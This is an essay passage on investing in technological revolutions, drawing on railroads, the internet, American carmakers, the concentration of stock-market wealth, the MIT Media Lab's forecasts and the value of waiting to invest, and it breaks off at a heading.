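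| | Model (six-year version) | Internet | Railroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta of new shares | 0.7 to 1.65 | 1.0 to 2.0 (1997–2002) | 0.2 to 1.8 (1850–56) |
| Volatility of new shares near adoption | over 65% | 47% | 33.5% |
| Volatility of other shares near adoption | 38% | 21% | 23.1% |
| Fall in new shares' prices | about half | about three quarters | 58% |

The model gets the direction right in every row, but the sizes fit less well. It makes both kinds of share far more volatile than they were and produces too small a crash for the internet. For the internet comparison, Pástor and Veronesi shortened the revolution from eight years to six, arguing that the internet had spread quickly. In the model, faster adoption produces a bigger rise and fall.

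Before 1848, no month has more than five railroad shares with a usable return, so Pástor and Veronesi interpolated prices across gaps of up to three months. They calculated each beta from only 36 monthly returns, so the estimates are rough, but noise alone is unlikely to explain an increase from 0.2 to 1.8.

The price index also leaves out dividends, which softened the loss. At the end of 1852, railroad shares had a dividend yield of 6.3%. If dividends stayed at that level, an investor who put $100 into the shares in June 1853 would have collected about $27 in dividends by October 1857 and owned shares worth $42, a loss of about 31%.

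Dividends probably did stay near that level. By the end of 1857 the shares sold for only 6.5 times dividends, a ratio 59% lower than five years earlier, and the share price had fallen by almost exactly the same proportion. The dates and the firms don't match perfectly, but it looks as if the railroads kept paying dividends and investors valued each dollar of them much less, which is roughly what the model predicts. A buyer at the end of 1857 got a yield of about 15%, so once again the people with cash after the crash got the best terms.

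Investors might have wanted a higher return in 1857 for other reasons, including an embezzlement at a large trust company in August, the sinking of a ship carrying government gold in September, falling grain prices and a wave of bank failures. Pástor and Veronesi reply that interest rates had started to rise, and shares to fall, some months before the banking panic. Investors also demanded unusually high interest on risky corporate bonds, relative to safe ones, from 1857 to 1859. Both facts show that investors had become more worried about risk, but not that railroads were the reason.

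The dating is a weakness in both tests. Nobody can observe when an economy commits to a technology, so Pástor and Veronesi infer it largely from share prices. They put internet adoption at about 2002 because beta and volatility peaked then and prices reached their low, but the model is supposed to predict those same patterns. Some evidence for the dates doesn't depend on share prices. American productivity growth rose from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004 and 2005, and the Mississippi bridge and the end of the Illinois Central's construction give a date for the railroads.

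### Could over-optimism explain it just as well?

Most of these facts also fit a simpler explanation, in which investors become too optimistic about a new technology and later correct themselves. That explanation predicts high valuations, volatile prices, a crash, and worse crashes for technologies that are more uncertain and arrive faster. The model assumes that investors agree with one another, know every parameter except ψ, update their beliefs perfectly, and never borrow, panic or have to sell.

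Pástor and Veronesi base their reply on beta, a measure of systematic risk. They say that explanations based on irrational investors typically have no role for systematic risk, so over-optimism alone is unlikely to account for the sharp rise in beta during both episodes. They also cite a study of 252 traditional firms that launched commercial websites. Firm-specific risk rose for firms that launched sites before March 2000, when prices were rising, while firms that launched later became more exposed to the whole market, as the model predicts.

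The beta evidence is the best support for the model, but it isn't decisive. Investors who lose money on one group of shares and need cash may sell their other shares too, which would make the two groups fall together and raise beta even if the technology hadn't changed.

Pástor and Veronesi do not claim to have ruled out over-optimism. The investor in their model puts almost nothing into the new technology before adopting it, so the model can't explain overbuilding. In the 1990s firms laid billions of dollars' worth of optical fibre that was still unused when the paper came out, and they accept that irrationality may have contributed to both the overbuilding and share prices. This limitation also matters for the railroads, where total investment rose from about $300 million in 1850 to about $1,150 million in 1860.

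Studies of two British booms give the model little support. Campbell and Turner found little evidence that a rise in beta caused the railway bubble. Quinn (2016), in *Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance*, looked at bicycle shares in the 1890s, when air-filled tyres and better frames created a craze for cycling. His index of the shares rose by more than 200% in early 1896 and had fallen 76% from its peak by the end of 1898. Beta did not change significantly, and prices reached their low much later than the model predicts. Of the 141 companies whose fate he traced, 122 went bankrupt, reorganised or closed. Even on generous assumptions about the return that investors wanted, dividends grew far too slowly to justify the prices. Quinn concludes that speculation explains the boom better than the model does.

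A supporter of the model could answer that the British economy never came to depend on bicycles, so this wasn't a technological revolution in the model's sense. But that would mean shares in a new technology can triple and then lose three quarters of their value without any shift from idiosyncratic to systematic risk, so there is less need for such a shift to explain the other booms.

### Does the model really produce a crash?

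A more damaging objection is that the main version of the model gives the investor one chance to adopt the technology, on a date fixed in advance, while real firms can adopt whenever they like. Pástor and Veronesi also solved a version with flexible timing and reported very similar results. For that version, however, they showed the market-to-book ratio, which is the value of a firm's shares divided by the capital on its books, and not the share price.

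In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) ran the original computer code and found that, with the standard parameter values and a freely chosen adoption date, the price rises steadily until adoption. The ratio of price to capital still rises and then falls, because investors expect the new firms' unusually high productivity to drift back towards its average. But the firms' capital grows faster than the ratio shrinks, so the price keeps rising. For example, if the ratio falls by 20% while capital doubles, the shares are worth 60% more.

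Their explanation comes from a neat approximation. Suppose that a share would be worth 100 if the economy were never going to adopt the technology, and 20 if it adopted today. Then

price ≈ 100^w × 20^(1−w)

where w is the expected wait until adoption, as a fraction of the time remaining. If investors expect adoption halfway through that time, the price is about 45. When the investor can adopt at any time, good results shorten the expected wait a little, and the price takes on a little more of the discount. The good news about profits is worth more than that, so the price goes up.

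A fixed date for the adoption decision changes this. Just before that date, slightly better results can switch the investor from never adopting to adopting immediately, so the full discount enters the price all at once. The same happens in the example above, where the price falls from 100 to 80 because round two is the last chance to adopt and a few percentage points of probability determine whether the investor does.

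Gutierrez and Ready found that when the adoption date can be chosen freely, the model produces a crash only under strange conditions. Investors had to dislike risk intensely, shocks to profits had to fade by half in under six months, and the technology had to be at least four standard deviations better than expected. I think this seriously weakens the theory's claim that crashes are a normal part of technological revolutions even when investors are rational. The claim might hold if firms faced something close to a real deadline, such as a common standard they had to accept or reject together, but Pástor and Veronesi did not show that this happened with railroads or the internet.

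Gutierrez and Ready also compared the model with profits. If the model is right, prices should fall near the end of a revolution while the new firms' profits are still improving. When internet shares collapsed, profits collapsed too. The railroads fit this prediction somewhat better if their dividends held up, as the ratios suggest, though steady dividends are not the same as improving profits. For AI, Gutierrez and Ready found that share prices and profits rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. They think adoption is far enough along that the fall in prices predicted by the model should have begun by now, but concede that nobody can measure the probability of adoption precisely.

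So an investor shouldn't count on this mechanism to lower prices when a technology succeeds. The point about hindsight still holds without the deadline, because a list of technologies that succeeded will always make the early good news look more predictable than it was.

### Investing to find out

The model does not address overbuilding, but in *Self-Discovery in Real Investment Decisions* (2026), Christo Pirinsky and Michael Tseng of the University of Central Florida offer a rational explanation for that too. They assume that each firm is unsure whether it can use the new technology well and can find out only by spending money on it. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, by contrast, the investor learns for almost nothing by watching a few small firms.

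The technology can be used in N kinds of project. A share p of firms are suited to exactly one kind, and the rest are suited to none. In each round a new kind of project becomes possible, and a firm can stake one or more units of capital on it. If the project suits the firm, it pays R for every unit staked, and the firm can put all its remaining capital into that kind of project from then on. Otherwise the firm loses its stake and learns that this kind does not suit it. Capital the firm holds back shrinks by a fraction δ each round.

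In this setting a firm never gains by waiting, because it loses capital and learns nothing. How much it invests at once depends on its patience. If the firm values a payment one round later at β times its value now, it invests all its capital immediately when β(1−δ) is at most ½. Otherwise it invests one unit at a time until it finds its project or runs short of money.

If p = 0.6, N = 25, δ = 6% and each firm starts with 55 units, a first attempt has a 2.4% chance of success. After ten rounds, 24% of firms have found their project. Among the firms still searching at the start of the tenth round, just over half are not suited to any project, and by the start of the twentieth that share is 74%. A firm that succeeds in round one has about 51 units left to expand with, compared with 22 for one that succeeds in round ten.

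The result is a surge of early investment, then many failures, and eventually a few large survivors, although no firm has made a mistake. The boom is larger when p is higher, because more firms can then make use of the technology. Pirinsky and Tseng suggest that this makes property more prone to such booms than AI, which demands more specialised skills. The prediction about p resembles Goldfarb and Kirsch's finding that bubbles are more likely when there are many novice investors, although the participants here are firms spending on projects, not people buying shares. The boom is also larger when firms have more capital, and more of the spending comes at the start when more firms are impatient.

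Pirinsky and Tseng mention the British railways of the 1840s and the internet as examples, but they don't test the model on data from either. Some of its conditions are also hard to meet. With δ at 6%, a firm bets everything at once only if it values a dollar next round at 53 cents or less, which is extraordinarily impatient if a round lasts a year. The model also assumes that firms learn nothing from each other's failures, which in practice are often public and instructive.

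The model contains no share prices, so it can't show what an outside investor would have earned, but it does indicate how much a successful project has to pay. Pirinsky and Tseng's results still hold when a firm could invest elsewhere, provided the alternative returns less than pR/N per unit. With the numbers above, if the alternative only returns the money invested, a project that suits its firm has to pay back about 42 times the stake for the results to hold.

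## Cars in America, when the industry was obvious and the winners were not

The American car industry followed much the same sequence as in Pirinsky and Tseng's model: firms rushed in, a great many failed, and a few large ones survived. Klepper (2001), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, traced every company that sold cars to the American public from 1895 to 1966. Entry peaked in 1907, when 82 firms joined the industry. The number of producers peaked at 272 in 1909 and had fallen to 9 by 1941.

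American factories made about 22,000 motor vehicles in 1904 and 5.3 million in 1929. Sales took off around 1913, and half of American households had a car by 1923 (Mazzucato, 2001, *Risk, Variety and Volatility in the PC Industry*). Ford's introduction of the moving assembly line in 1913 best marks the recognition date, since after that it was hard to doubt that cars would replace horses. By then the number of car makers had been falling for four years.

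Mazzucato reports an early study of 180 carmakers, which found that they lasted eight years on average and half were gone within six. These were the more substantial firms. A count that includes very small producers reaches 2,197, and one that also includes companies that planned a car but never made one exceeds 5,000.

### Why so few firms survived

Klepper's explanation is that research pays better for large firms. In his model, firm i's cost of making one car is

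cᵢ = c − aᵢ·g(rᵢ) + εᵢ

Here c is a cost common to all firms, rᵢ is what the firm spends on improving its technology, aᵢ is how good it is at this, and g turns spending into savings, with diminishing returns. εᵢ is bad luck, which can only raise costs. Rivals copy every improvement after one period, so the innovator can profit from it only until then.

An improvement that saves $10 a car is worth $1 million to a firm that makes 100,000 cars and $5,000 to a firm that makes 500, so the large firm can afford to spend far more on finding it. Rapid growth is expensive, so firms that entered early have a head start that newcomers can't quickly close. Firms also copy each other's improvements, which lowers everyone's costs, raises output and brings down the price. Because newcomers start small, eventually even very capable ones can't make a profit, and entry stops. Existing firms keep leaving, because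 a small firm on a thin margin may not survive one bad year.

In the model, firms that entered early and had good people were more likely to succeed, so the winners were not random. Klepper thinks people were good mainly because they had experience in a related industry or at a successful car maker. Detroit had no car manufacturer until 1901, but by 1915 its firms produced 13 of the 15 leading makes. He attributes this to four successful early firms around Detroit, whose employees left to found other successful firms nearby.

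An investor who backed the two largest carmakers in 1911 would have chosen well. Ford and General Motors (GM) already had 38% of output between them, and their joint share passed 60% in the 1920s. But fourteen Detroit firms ranked among the industry's leaders at some point between 1911 and 1920, and after 1930 just three companies, GM, Ford and Chrysler, made over 80% of American cars. Chrysler dates from 1924, when Walter Chrysler reorganised Maxwell and Chalmers, two leading makers that had merged after they began to struggle. An investor who bought Maxwell in its good years did badly, even though the firm became part of Chrysler.

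### Which car makers an investor could buy

The first American car companies to issue shares did so in the late 1890s, and Taylor, the chief economist of Global Financial Data, found that all of them made electric cars. Someone who foresaw the rise of the car in 1899 and bought shares in car companies would probably have invested in electric cars, which later lost out to gasoline cars.

Buying a promising petrol car maker was not easy either. O'Sullivan (2007), in *The Expansion of the U.S. Stock Market, 1885–1930*, concludes that the United States was still far from having a broad stock market in the early 1910s. It took the First World War and the enthusiasm of the 1920s to create one, and by then the shakeout was well advanced. White (2013) finds that when new technologies produced a flood of share issues in the 1920s, the regional exchanges competed successfully with New York for them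 because they more easily accommodated risky and unfamiliar industries.

Ford was not for sale at all. The company that made the Model T sold no shares to the public until 1956, so ordinary investors could not own it during the whole period in which cars replaced horses. (Privately owned AI laboratories have since put investors in a similar position.)

Investors who can't choose between the makers of a new product sometimes buy shares in their suppliers instead. Early car investors could have bought shares in tyre makers. *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation* counts 157 American tyre makers in 1917 and another 249 that entered over the next five years, but tyre making then had a shakeout too.

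### General Motors against the rest

Nobody can say exactly how much better an investor in GM did than one who bought shares in every listed car maker. The standard database of American share returns begins in 1926, when most of the car makers had already disappeared. Mazzucato's share prices go back to 1918 but cover only eight of the largest firms, so they leave out nearly all the failures.

Market shares give a rough answer, assuming that investors always valued car makers in proportion to the number of cars they made and that Ford and GM each had half of their combined 38% share in 1911. By 1960, according to Mazzucato, GM had 49% of domestic output and Ford had 31%. The table shows what $1,000 would have become if the industry as a whole had returned 10% a year, about the normal return on shares.

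| $1,000 invested in 1911 in | Share of output, 1911 | Share of output, 1960 | Value in 1960 | Annualised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every maker, including Ford | 100% | 100% | $107,000 | 10.0% |
| Every maker except Ford | 81% | 69% | $91,000 | 9.6% |
| GM alone | 19% | 49% | $275,000 | 12.1% |
| Every maker except Ford and GM | 62% | 20% | $34,000 | 7.5% |

The buyer of GM ends up with two and a half times as much as the buyer of the whole industry, but the difference in return is only about two percentage points a year over 49 years. The gap is modest because the industry basket, weighted by size, starts with a fifth of its money in GM. Leaving Ford out of the basket reduces the final sum surprisingly little, but leaving out both companies reduces it by two thirds.

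The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. GM grew partly by taking over other makers, and any new shares issued to pay for them would lower the return on the old ones. But GM presumably earned more per car than makers heading for bankruptcy, so its fraction of the industry's value probably grew by more than its fraction of output. The 10% is also an assumption, but a different figure would move all four rows together.

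A basket with equal stakes would have done much worse, because most of the money would have gone into firms that were about to disappear. If an investor had somehow split their money equally among the 272 makers of 1909, and only nine were worth anything by 1941, those nine would have had to grow thirtyfold, on average, just to return the original money, and more than 600-fold to earn 10% a year. The growth needed was actually lower, because some failing makers sold out to others for a decent price.

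Car shares were also volatile, which made them hard to hold on to. Mazzucato calculated what their prices should have been if investors had known future dividends and discounted them at a constant rate. From 1918 to the early 1930s, actual prices swung far more than these calculated prices. The gap began to narrow in the late 1920s, as new inventions became rarer and market shares settled. Mazzucato argues that the discount rate shouldn't have been constant, because the risk of owning a car maker was high and changeable while nobody knew which firms would win. Another possible explanation is that investors overreacted.

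She also found no stable long-run relationship between returns on car shares and returns on the whole market until about 1957, a generation after half of households had a car. This fits poorly with Pástor and Veronesi's model, in which the new technology's risk becomes systematic when the economy adopts it. But the test is crude, using yearly figures for a few large firms, so it is only weak evidence against their railroad and internet results.

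### Displacement risk

An investor who owned every listed American share in 1900 would have owned many railroads and practically none of the future car industry. In *Displacement risk and asset returns*, Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012) study the risk that innovation will bring new competitors, reducing existing firms' profits and making older workers' skills less valuable. They call this displacement risk. Shareholders would like to insure themselves by agreeing in advance to share the gains with the people who will found and work for the new firms. They can't, because those people have no firms to share yet, and some are still children.

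Suppose that all listed firms together are worth $100 billion and that a fund owns 1% of each. A newcomer takes some of their customers. By the time it lists its shares, it is worth $50 billion, which belongs to its founders and early backers, and the old firms have fallen to $90 billion. The total value of the stock market has risen by 40%, but the fund has lost 10%. To own the same share of every firm again, the fund has to sell some of its old shares and buy the newcomer at full price, which leaves it with 0.64% of each firm instead of 1%.

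Holding shares in more firms doesn't remove this risk, because it affects existing firms together. Gârleanu and colleagues use it to help explain why shares have returned so much more than safe assets, and why shares with low prices relative to their assets have earned more than expensive "growth" shares, a gap known as the value premium. Growth firms are more likely to displace others, so their shares partly insure investors against this risk, and investors accept a lower return on them. *Hedging the Singularity* suggests investors may do the same with AI shares.

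*Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015) finds that a significant part of the growth in the stock market's total value comes from new firms, and that a small part of the population receives these gains. *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2022 draft) treats the finance industry as a costly way of spreading the gains more widely. In its model, more disruption makes the shares of existing public companies riskier.

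Shareholders can still do well when technology advances. Morrow (2026), in *The last century was great for US stocks*, reports that American shares returned 10.1% a year from 1926 to 2025, against 3.3% for government debt, and that return is after a century of displacement. But investors can't use the growth of an economy, or even of its stock market, to estimate what existing shares will return. The gap between the two is bigger when change is faster and when the winners list on the stock market later.

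### How much innovators keep

Even the firms that displaced others passed most of the benefit on to buyers. Car prices fell by almost 70% after inflation between 1906 and 1940, according to Mazzucato, and most of the improvement for buyers came before 1918.

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators across the American economy kept about 2.2% of the benefits of innovation between 1948 and 2001. He based the estimate on Schumpeterian profit, the profit a firm earns from an innovation above the normal return on its capital. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he extends the calculation to major industries and again concludes that innovators keep a minuscule fraction.

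The estimate depends mainly on two numbers. When an innovation lowers costs, the innovator at first keeps a share α of the saving and customers get the rest through lower prices. Nordhaus inferred from the behaviour of prices, profits and productivity that α is about 7%. Rivals then copy the innovation and patents expire, so the innovator's share shrinks at a yearly rate λ, which he judged to be about 20%. In a stripped-down version of the calculation, a saving of $1 a year forever has a present value of 1/k, where k is the discount rate, and the innovator's shrinking slice of it has a present value of α/(k + λ). The innovator therefore keeps

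α × k/(k + λ)

of the total. With α at 7%, λ at 20% and a discount rate of 9%, this comes to 2.2%. If copying were much slower and λ were only 5%, innovators would keep 4.5%. They could never keep more than 7%, however long they held off their rivals, so most of the disagreement should be about α.

That estimate is uncertain because economy-wide data mix the effects of innovation with everything else that moves profits and prices. Some productivity growth comes from better schooling and public research, which no firm could have charged for, so firms probably keep a larger share of the value of their own innovations than that estimate. Other benefits of innovation never appear in the productivity statistics, and counting them would lower the share. The data also end in 2001, before most of the growth of today's largest technology companies.

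Innovators can still be good investments even if they capture only a small share of the benefit they create. Two percent of the benefit from something like the car is an enormous sum, and if it goes to three companies rather than 272, each of the three does very well. Low value capture is a problem mainly for anyone who assumes that a technology's makers will earn profits similar in size to its economic benefit.

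### A few firms make nearly all the money

Cars were not unusual in having so few winners. Bessembinder (2026), in *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, measured how much wealth each listed American company created for its shareholders from 1926 to 2025. A company creates wealth when its shareholders earn more than they would have on Treasury bills (short-term government debt). If a company worth $100 billion returns 2% in a month when bills pay 0.3%, it has created $1.7 billion. Bessembinder added up these monthly amounts over each company's life, with interest at the Treasury bill rate.

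Of the 29,081 firms, 1,082 (3.7%) account for the entire $91 trillion total, and 46 account for half. About 59% of firms left their shareholders worse off than Treasury bills would have, and the median share lost 6.9% over its lifetime.

The 3.7% figure sounds slightly more extreme than it is because it is based on net gains. The losing firms destroyed $10.7 trillion, and another 10,802 firms created just enough to offset that. The top 1,082 firms made about 90% of all gains before subtracting losses.

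Wealth creation has become more concentrated. Up to 2016, 89 firms accounted for half the total, and from 2017 to 2025 only 13 did. Five technology companies (Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon) created 21.4% of the century's wealth. The pattern isn't confined to America. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* describes a study of more than 64,000 shares worldwide from 1991 to 2020, in which 2.4% of firms created all the net wealth.

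Altria, a cigarette maker rather than a technology company, had the highest cumulative return of any share over the century. It returned 16.5% a year, which turned $1 into $4.4 million. Bessembinder's thirty best performers had a median return of only 13% a year, but they had been listed for 94 years on average.

GM went bankrupt in 2009, yet a ranking by the W. P. Carey School of Business (2018) placed it among the twenty largest creators of wealth since 1926, because it had paid its shareholders more than $64 billion in dividends. Its shares left the stock exchange at $0.61, having sold for $93 less than a decade earlier. An investor who bought at $93 and held on lost nearly everything, despite having chosen one of the market's biggest long-term winners.

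Chance alone would produce a very uneven distribution of returns, so the existence of a few big winners doesn't show that a good investor could have spotted them. If every share were equally likely to gain 60% or lose 40% each year, all of them would have the same expected return of 10%. After ten years, the average share would be worth 2.6 times its original price, but the median share would have lost 18% of its value, and only about one share in six would have beaten the average. A historian could write a convincing account of why those firms succeeded, even though no firm was better than any other.

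One lesson people draw from Bessembinder's numbers is that owning the whole market guarantees holding the winners. An investor who does this owns each of the 46 top firms from the day it lists, without needing to know which they are. The guarantee covers only listed firms, bought at the price on the day, and the investor can still lose money. In *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market* (Morrow, 2026), Bessembinder warns that the market could drop 50% in less than a year.

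Investors who choose only a few firms often miss the winners. Ten firms picked at random from the full list of 29,081 have a 68% chance of including none of the 1,082 winners. This overstates the difficulty, because successful firms stay listed for much longer than others. In the data up to 2016, they made up about 14% of the firms listed in a typical month, which reduces the chance of missing them all to about 23%. But owning one winner among ten is often not enough to beat the market. In simulations with American shares up to 2016, random portfolios of 25 shares beat Treasury bills in 87% of decades but beat the market in only 45%.

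By the same numbers, a portfolio concentrated in the right few firms would have earned extremely high returns. Bessembinder says the crucial question for investors is whether they think they have the skill to identify such firms in advance. Foreseeing that cars would replace horses took a different skill, which was common by 1913. An investor who bought the whole American market in 1926 got GM without having to choose it, but couldn't own Ford until it went public in 1956.

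## The MIT Media Lab's forecasts and the value of waiting

By 1913 it took no special foresight to see that cars would replace horses. In the 1980s, researchers at the Media Lab, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), foresaw a good deal of today's consumer technology long before most people could buy it. The writer Stewart Brand (1987), in *The Media Lab*, described their work after spending three months there. Several of the forecasts have come true:

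- People would watch only sport and elections live, and everything else when it suited them. Nicholas Negroponte, the lab's director, said the test might be whether you could bet on it.
- A computer would assemble a newspaper for each reader and put the reader's own mail among the headlines.
- A computer would look through the day's television for its owner and pick out what to watch.
- People would talk to a computer secretary. A 1985 prototype took phone messages, arranged meetings with other people's computers and warned about traffic on the way to the airport, though it knew only about 150 words.
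- Sound, film and photography would all become digital.

A blog post written fifteen years after the book, also called *The Media Lab* (2002), said that the book would still be a good description of current technology if its dates and numbers were removed. But an investor needs the dates and numbers. Two engineers from the Bell telephone companies' research group told the lab that optical fibre might reach over half of American homes by 1996 and 90% by 2026, but hardly any homes had it in 1996.

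Some of the book's forecasts were wrong. Brand thought people would soon print their newspapers and books at home or in the office, and he expected a digital telephone service called ISDN to bring video calls by the early-to-mid 1990s. Readers who know how things turned out will notice the correct forecasts more easily, so the book's accuracy is probably a little overrated.

About a hundred sponsors, most of them companies, paid for an early look at this research. Kodak and Polaroid were among them, although Negroponte saw no reason for anyone to keep working with analogue film. Polaroid went bankrupt in 2001 and Kodak in 2012, after photography had gone digital. Apple, also a sponsor, came close to bankruptcy before it made the pocket computer a success.

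Many other companies tried the right idea at the wrong time. Most of these examples come from Gwern Branwen's *Timing Technology*, an essay that starts from Brand's book:

| Idea | Early attempt | Later success |
|---|---|---|
| Video calls | Videophone at the 1964 New York World's Fair | FaceTime, in everyday use by 2012 |
| News and shopping on a home screen | Knight-Ridder's videotex service, which lost $50 million by the mid-1980s | The web, from the mid-1990s |
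| Pocket computer with a touchscreen | General Magic, from 1989 | Apple's iPhone, 2007 |
| Virtual reality | Nintendo's Power Glove, 1989 | Oculus, which Facebook bought for over $2 billion in 2014 |
| Pet food online | Pets.com, which collapsed in 2000 | Chewy, which listed in 2019 |

Each idea had its own recognition date. For the pocket computer, it was the launch of the iPhone, twenty years after Brand's book. Over that period, even a tenfold gain would have beaten the market only modestly.

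### Why a correct forecast may be worth little

Branwen argues that people can often foresee what a technology will do, but not when, and that who makes money depends on the timing. Investors can rarely bet on the idea itself. Nobody in 1990 could buy a share in "smartphones", so the people who believed in them most had to start a company, which is an all-or-nothing bet on the timing.

Suppose a founder knows that a product will become feasible at some point in the next twenty years, with every year equally likely. The company can survive for three years without customers. If it launches now, there is a 15% chance it will still be operating when the product becomes feasible, so success has to pay almost seven times the stake to break even. Someone who could launch seven such companies, one after another, would be sure to have one operating at the right time, but most founders can afford only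 one or two.

Waiting until the timing is obvious doesn't solve the problem, because others keep trying in the meantime, and one of them eventually gets lucky and takes the market.

Outside investors may do no better. Branwen imagines somebody in 2000 who knows that the founder of the most successful social network will be worth $10 billion by 2010. To profit from this, they would have needed enough money to back every social network until one won. The essay adds that people who bought Facebook after it listed have gained little compared with even late private investors, but this claim has aged badly. Facebook's shares rose from their offering price of $38 in 2012 to about $585 at the end of 2024, a return of roughly 24% a year. Investors had recognised social networks by 2012, but they had not worked out how much money Facebook would make.

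Forecasts may still be useful to society. Branwen compares technological progress to Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown. The method tries each option with a probability equal to its current estimated chance of being the best, so it tries failed options less often but never rules them out. Overconfident founders do this experimenting for everyone else, and customers get most of the benefit when one succeeds. In Pirinsky and Tseng's model, only the firm that pays for a failed experiment learns from it, but in Branwen's account others also learn what is still missing.

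The essay suggests that venture capital firms could retry a good idea 2.5 years after it fails, then after another 5, 10 and 20 years. This is cheap, since four retries would cover 37.5 years. But an idea that becomes feasible just after the third retry has to wait nearly twenty years for the fourth, and a rival will almost certainly have taken it by then. The schedule makes more sense for a government research agency than for an investor with competitors.

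### Why the date is hard to know

The management scholars Rahul Kapoor and Ron Adner studied ten technologies for lithography, the process that prints circuits onto computer chips, over forty years. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that each new technology performed better than the existing one. The industry had planned for them to reach the mainstream within three to five years. They usually took twice as long, and many never reached it.

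In *Right Tech, Wrong Time*, Kapoor and Adner (2016) explain such delays by arguing that a new technology spreads fastest when everything it depends on is ready and the old one has little room left to improve. Electric cars needed charging stations and garages that could repair them, while hybrids could use existing petrol stations and so gained market share much faster. Petrol cars also still had room to improve, and became more efficient.

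A product that needs several parts can't be built until the last one is ready. Suppose it needs five, and each is equally likely to be ready at any time in the next ten years, independently of the others. Each part takes five years on average, but the full set takes 8.3, and the chance of having all five within five years is only 1 in 32. A forecaster who accurately predicts one part and ignores the rest will expect the product 3.3 years too early on average.

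According to Brand, cable television languished until 1975, when Jerry Levin, an executive at Time Inc., began sending the Home Box Office film channel to cable companies by satellite. Each company needed a $100,000 dish to receive it, and companies bought dishes because the films were good. By the time Levin stepped down as president of Home Box Office, half of Time's income came from television.

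Videotex needed somebody to pay for the terminals. American services such as Knight-Ridder's failed, but the French state telephone company gave terminals away. It had two million in use after four years and made over $100 million a year from them. So being too early does not fully explain Knight-Ridder's failure.

Experts could warn investors about missing parts, but they have little reason to. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, said that researchers had known for decades what was wrong with virtual reality headsets, but nobody wanted to publish a paper concluding that their field was useless and that they should not have a job for twenty years. In a 1969 poll that Branwen describes, most AI researchers expected human-level AI in 10 to 100 years, and there was fair agreement that hardware was not the main obstacle, though computers were at least a million times too weak. The range of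 dates still looks reasonable, but it was much too wide to guide investors.

### The option to wait

If the date is uncertain, an investor can sometimes wait for more information. The simplest investment rule is to invest when the present value of the benefits exceeds the cost. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) shows that this threshold is too low when the investment cannot be undone, because investing gives up the option to decide later.

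A hypothetical factory costs 100 to build, now or next year. If a firm builds it now, the factory earns 10 in the first year. After that it is worth 180 if customers appear and 60 if they don't, with equal chances. At a discount rate of 10%, building now is worth (10 + 120)/1.1 − 100, or about 18. That is positive, so under the simple rule the firm should build now.

If the firm waits a year, it builds only if customers appear. It makes 80 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is worth 40/1.1, or about 36, today. That is twice the value of building now, even though the firm gives up the first year's profit. If the firm could build now and get its 100 back when customers failed to appear, building now would also be worth 36. Being unable to recover the 100 therefore costs the firm 18.

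McDonald and Siegel let both the benefits and the cost change unpredictably over time. In the simpler version with a fixed cost I, the firm should invest when the present value of the benefits, V, satisfies

V ≥ I × β/(β − 1)

where β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²]

Here r is the interest rate, σ measures how much V fluctuates in a year, and δ is the yearly income from owning the finished project, as a fraction of V. A firm that waits gives up this income.

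| Conditions | Benefits needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|
| r = 4%, δ = 4%, σ = 20% | 2.0 |
| The same, but σ = 40% | 3.7 |
| The same as the first row, but δ = 8% | 1.4 |
| The same as the first row, with a 10% chance each year that the opportunity disappears | 1.5 |

The first row matches McDonald and Siegel's conclusion that, for reasonable values, it is best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Majd and Pindyck (1987), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, find that the simple rule can also lead to gross over-investment in projects that take a long time to build.

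This reasoning applies to founders, factory owners and others whose costs stay the same while they learn. It doesn't help someone considering a listed share, because by next year the price will already reflect what they were waiting to learn.

### When starting later means finishing sooner

The equipment can also get cheaper while an investor waits. In a half-joking paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out when this makes waiting worthwhile. They assumed that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law.

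Suppose a calculation would take N months on today's computer. If you wait s months, buy a faster one and then start, the total time is

s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Each month of waiting makes the computer faster by a factor of about 1 + ln 2/18, or 1 + 1/26. At first, then, waiting one month shortens the calculation by about N/26 months. If N is more than 26, that saves more than the month it costs, and you should wait. If N is less than 26, you should start now. Setting the derivative of the total time to zero gives the best wait:

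s = 26 × ln(N/26)

After that wait, the calculation always takes 26 months, whatever its original length. A 41.2-month job is best started after a year, and it then finishes 3.25 months earlier than if it had started at once. A ten-year job is best started after about 40 months, and it finishes in five and a half years, including the wait.

The threshold depends entirely on the speed of progress. If computing power doubled only every 36 months, the threshold would be 52 months instead of 26. Someone with a 60-month job who expected the faster rate but got the slower one would wait almost 22 months, hoping to save a year, and finish a month later than if they had started immediately. *Simulations* (2012), which does the same calculation, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso,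 2022) describes it as already breaking down.

The same arithmetic works against anyone who rents out computers, because some of their competitors waited and bought better ones. Suppose rents fall as fast as new equipment gets cheaper, at a continuous rate g, and the owner wants a return of k. Ignoring running costs and wear, a machine is worth its starting annual rent divided by k + g. If k is 10% and rents halve every 18 months, g is 46%, so the starting annual rent must be 56% of the machine's price, compared with 10% for land with a steady rent.

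Delay is also much more expensive for the owner of a machine, which loses 43% of its value if it stands idle for its first year. An ordinary firm loses 9% when all its profits arrive a year late. Rents may fall more slowly if demand grows faster than supply. Still, rapid improvement in chips reduces the value of those an investor already owns, even if the investor predicted it correctly.

### The case against waiting

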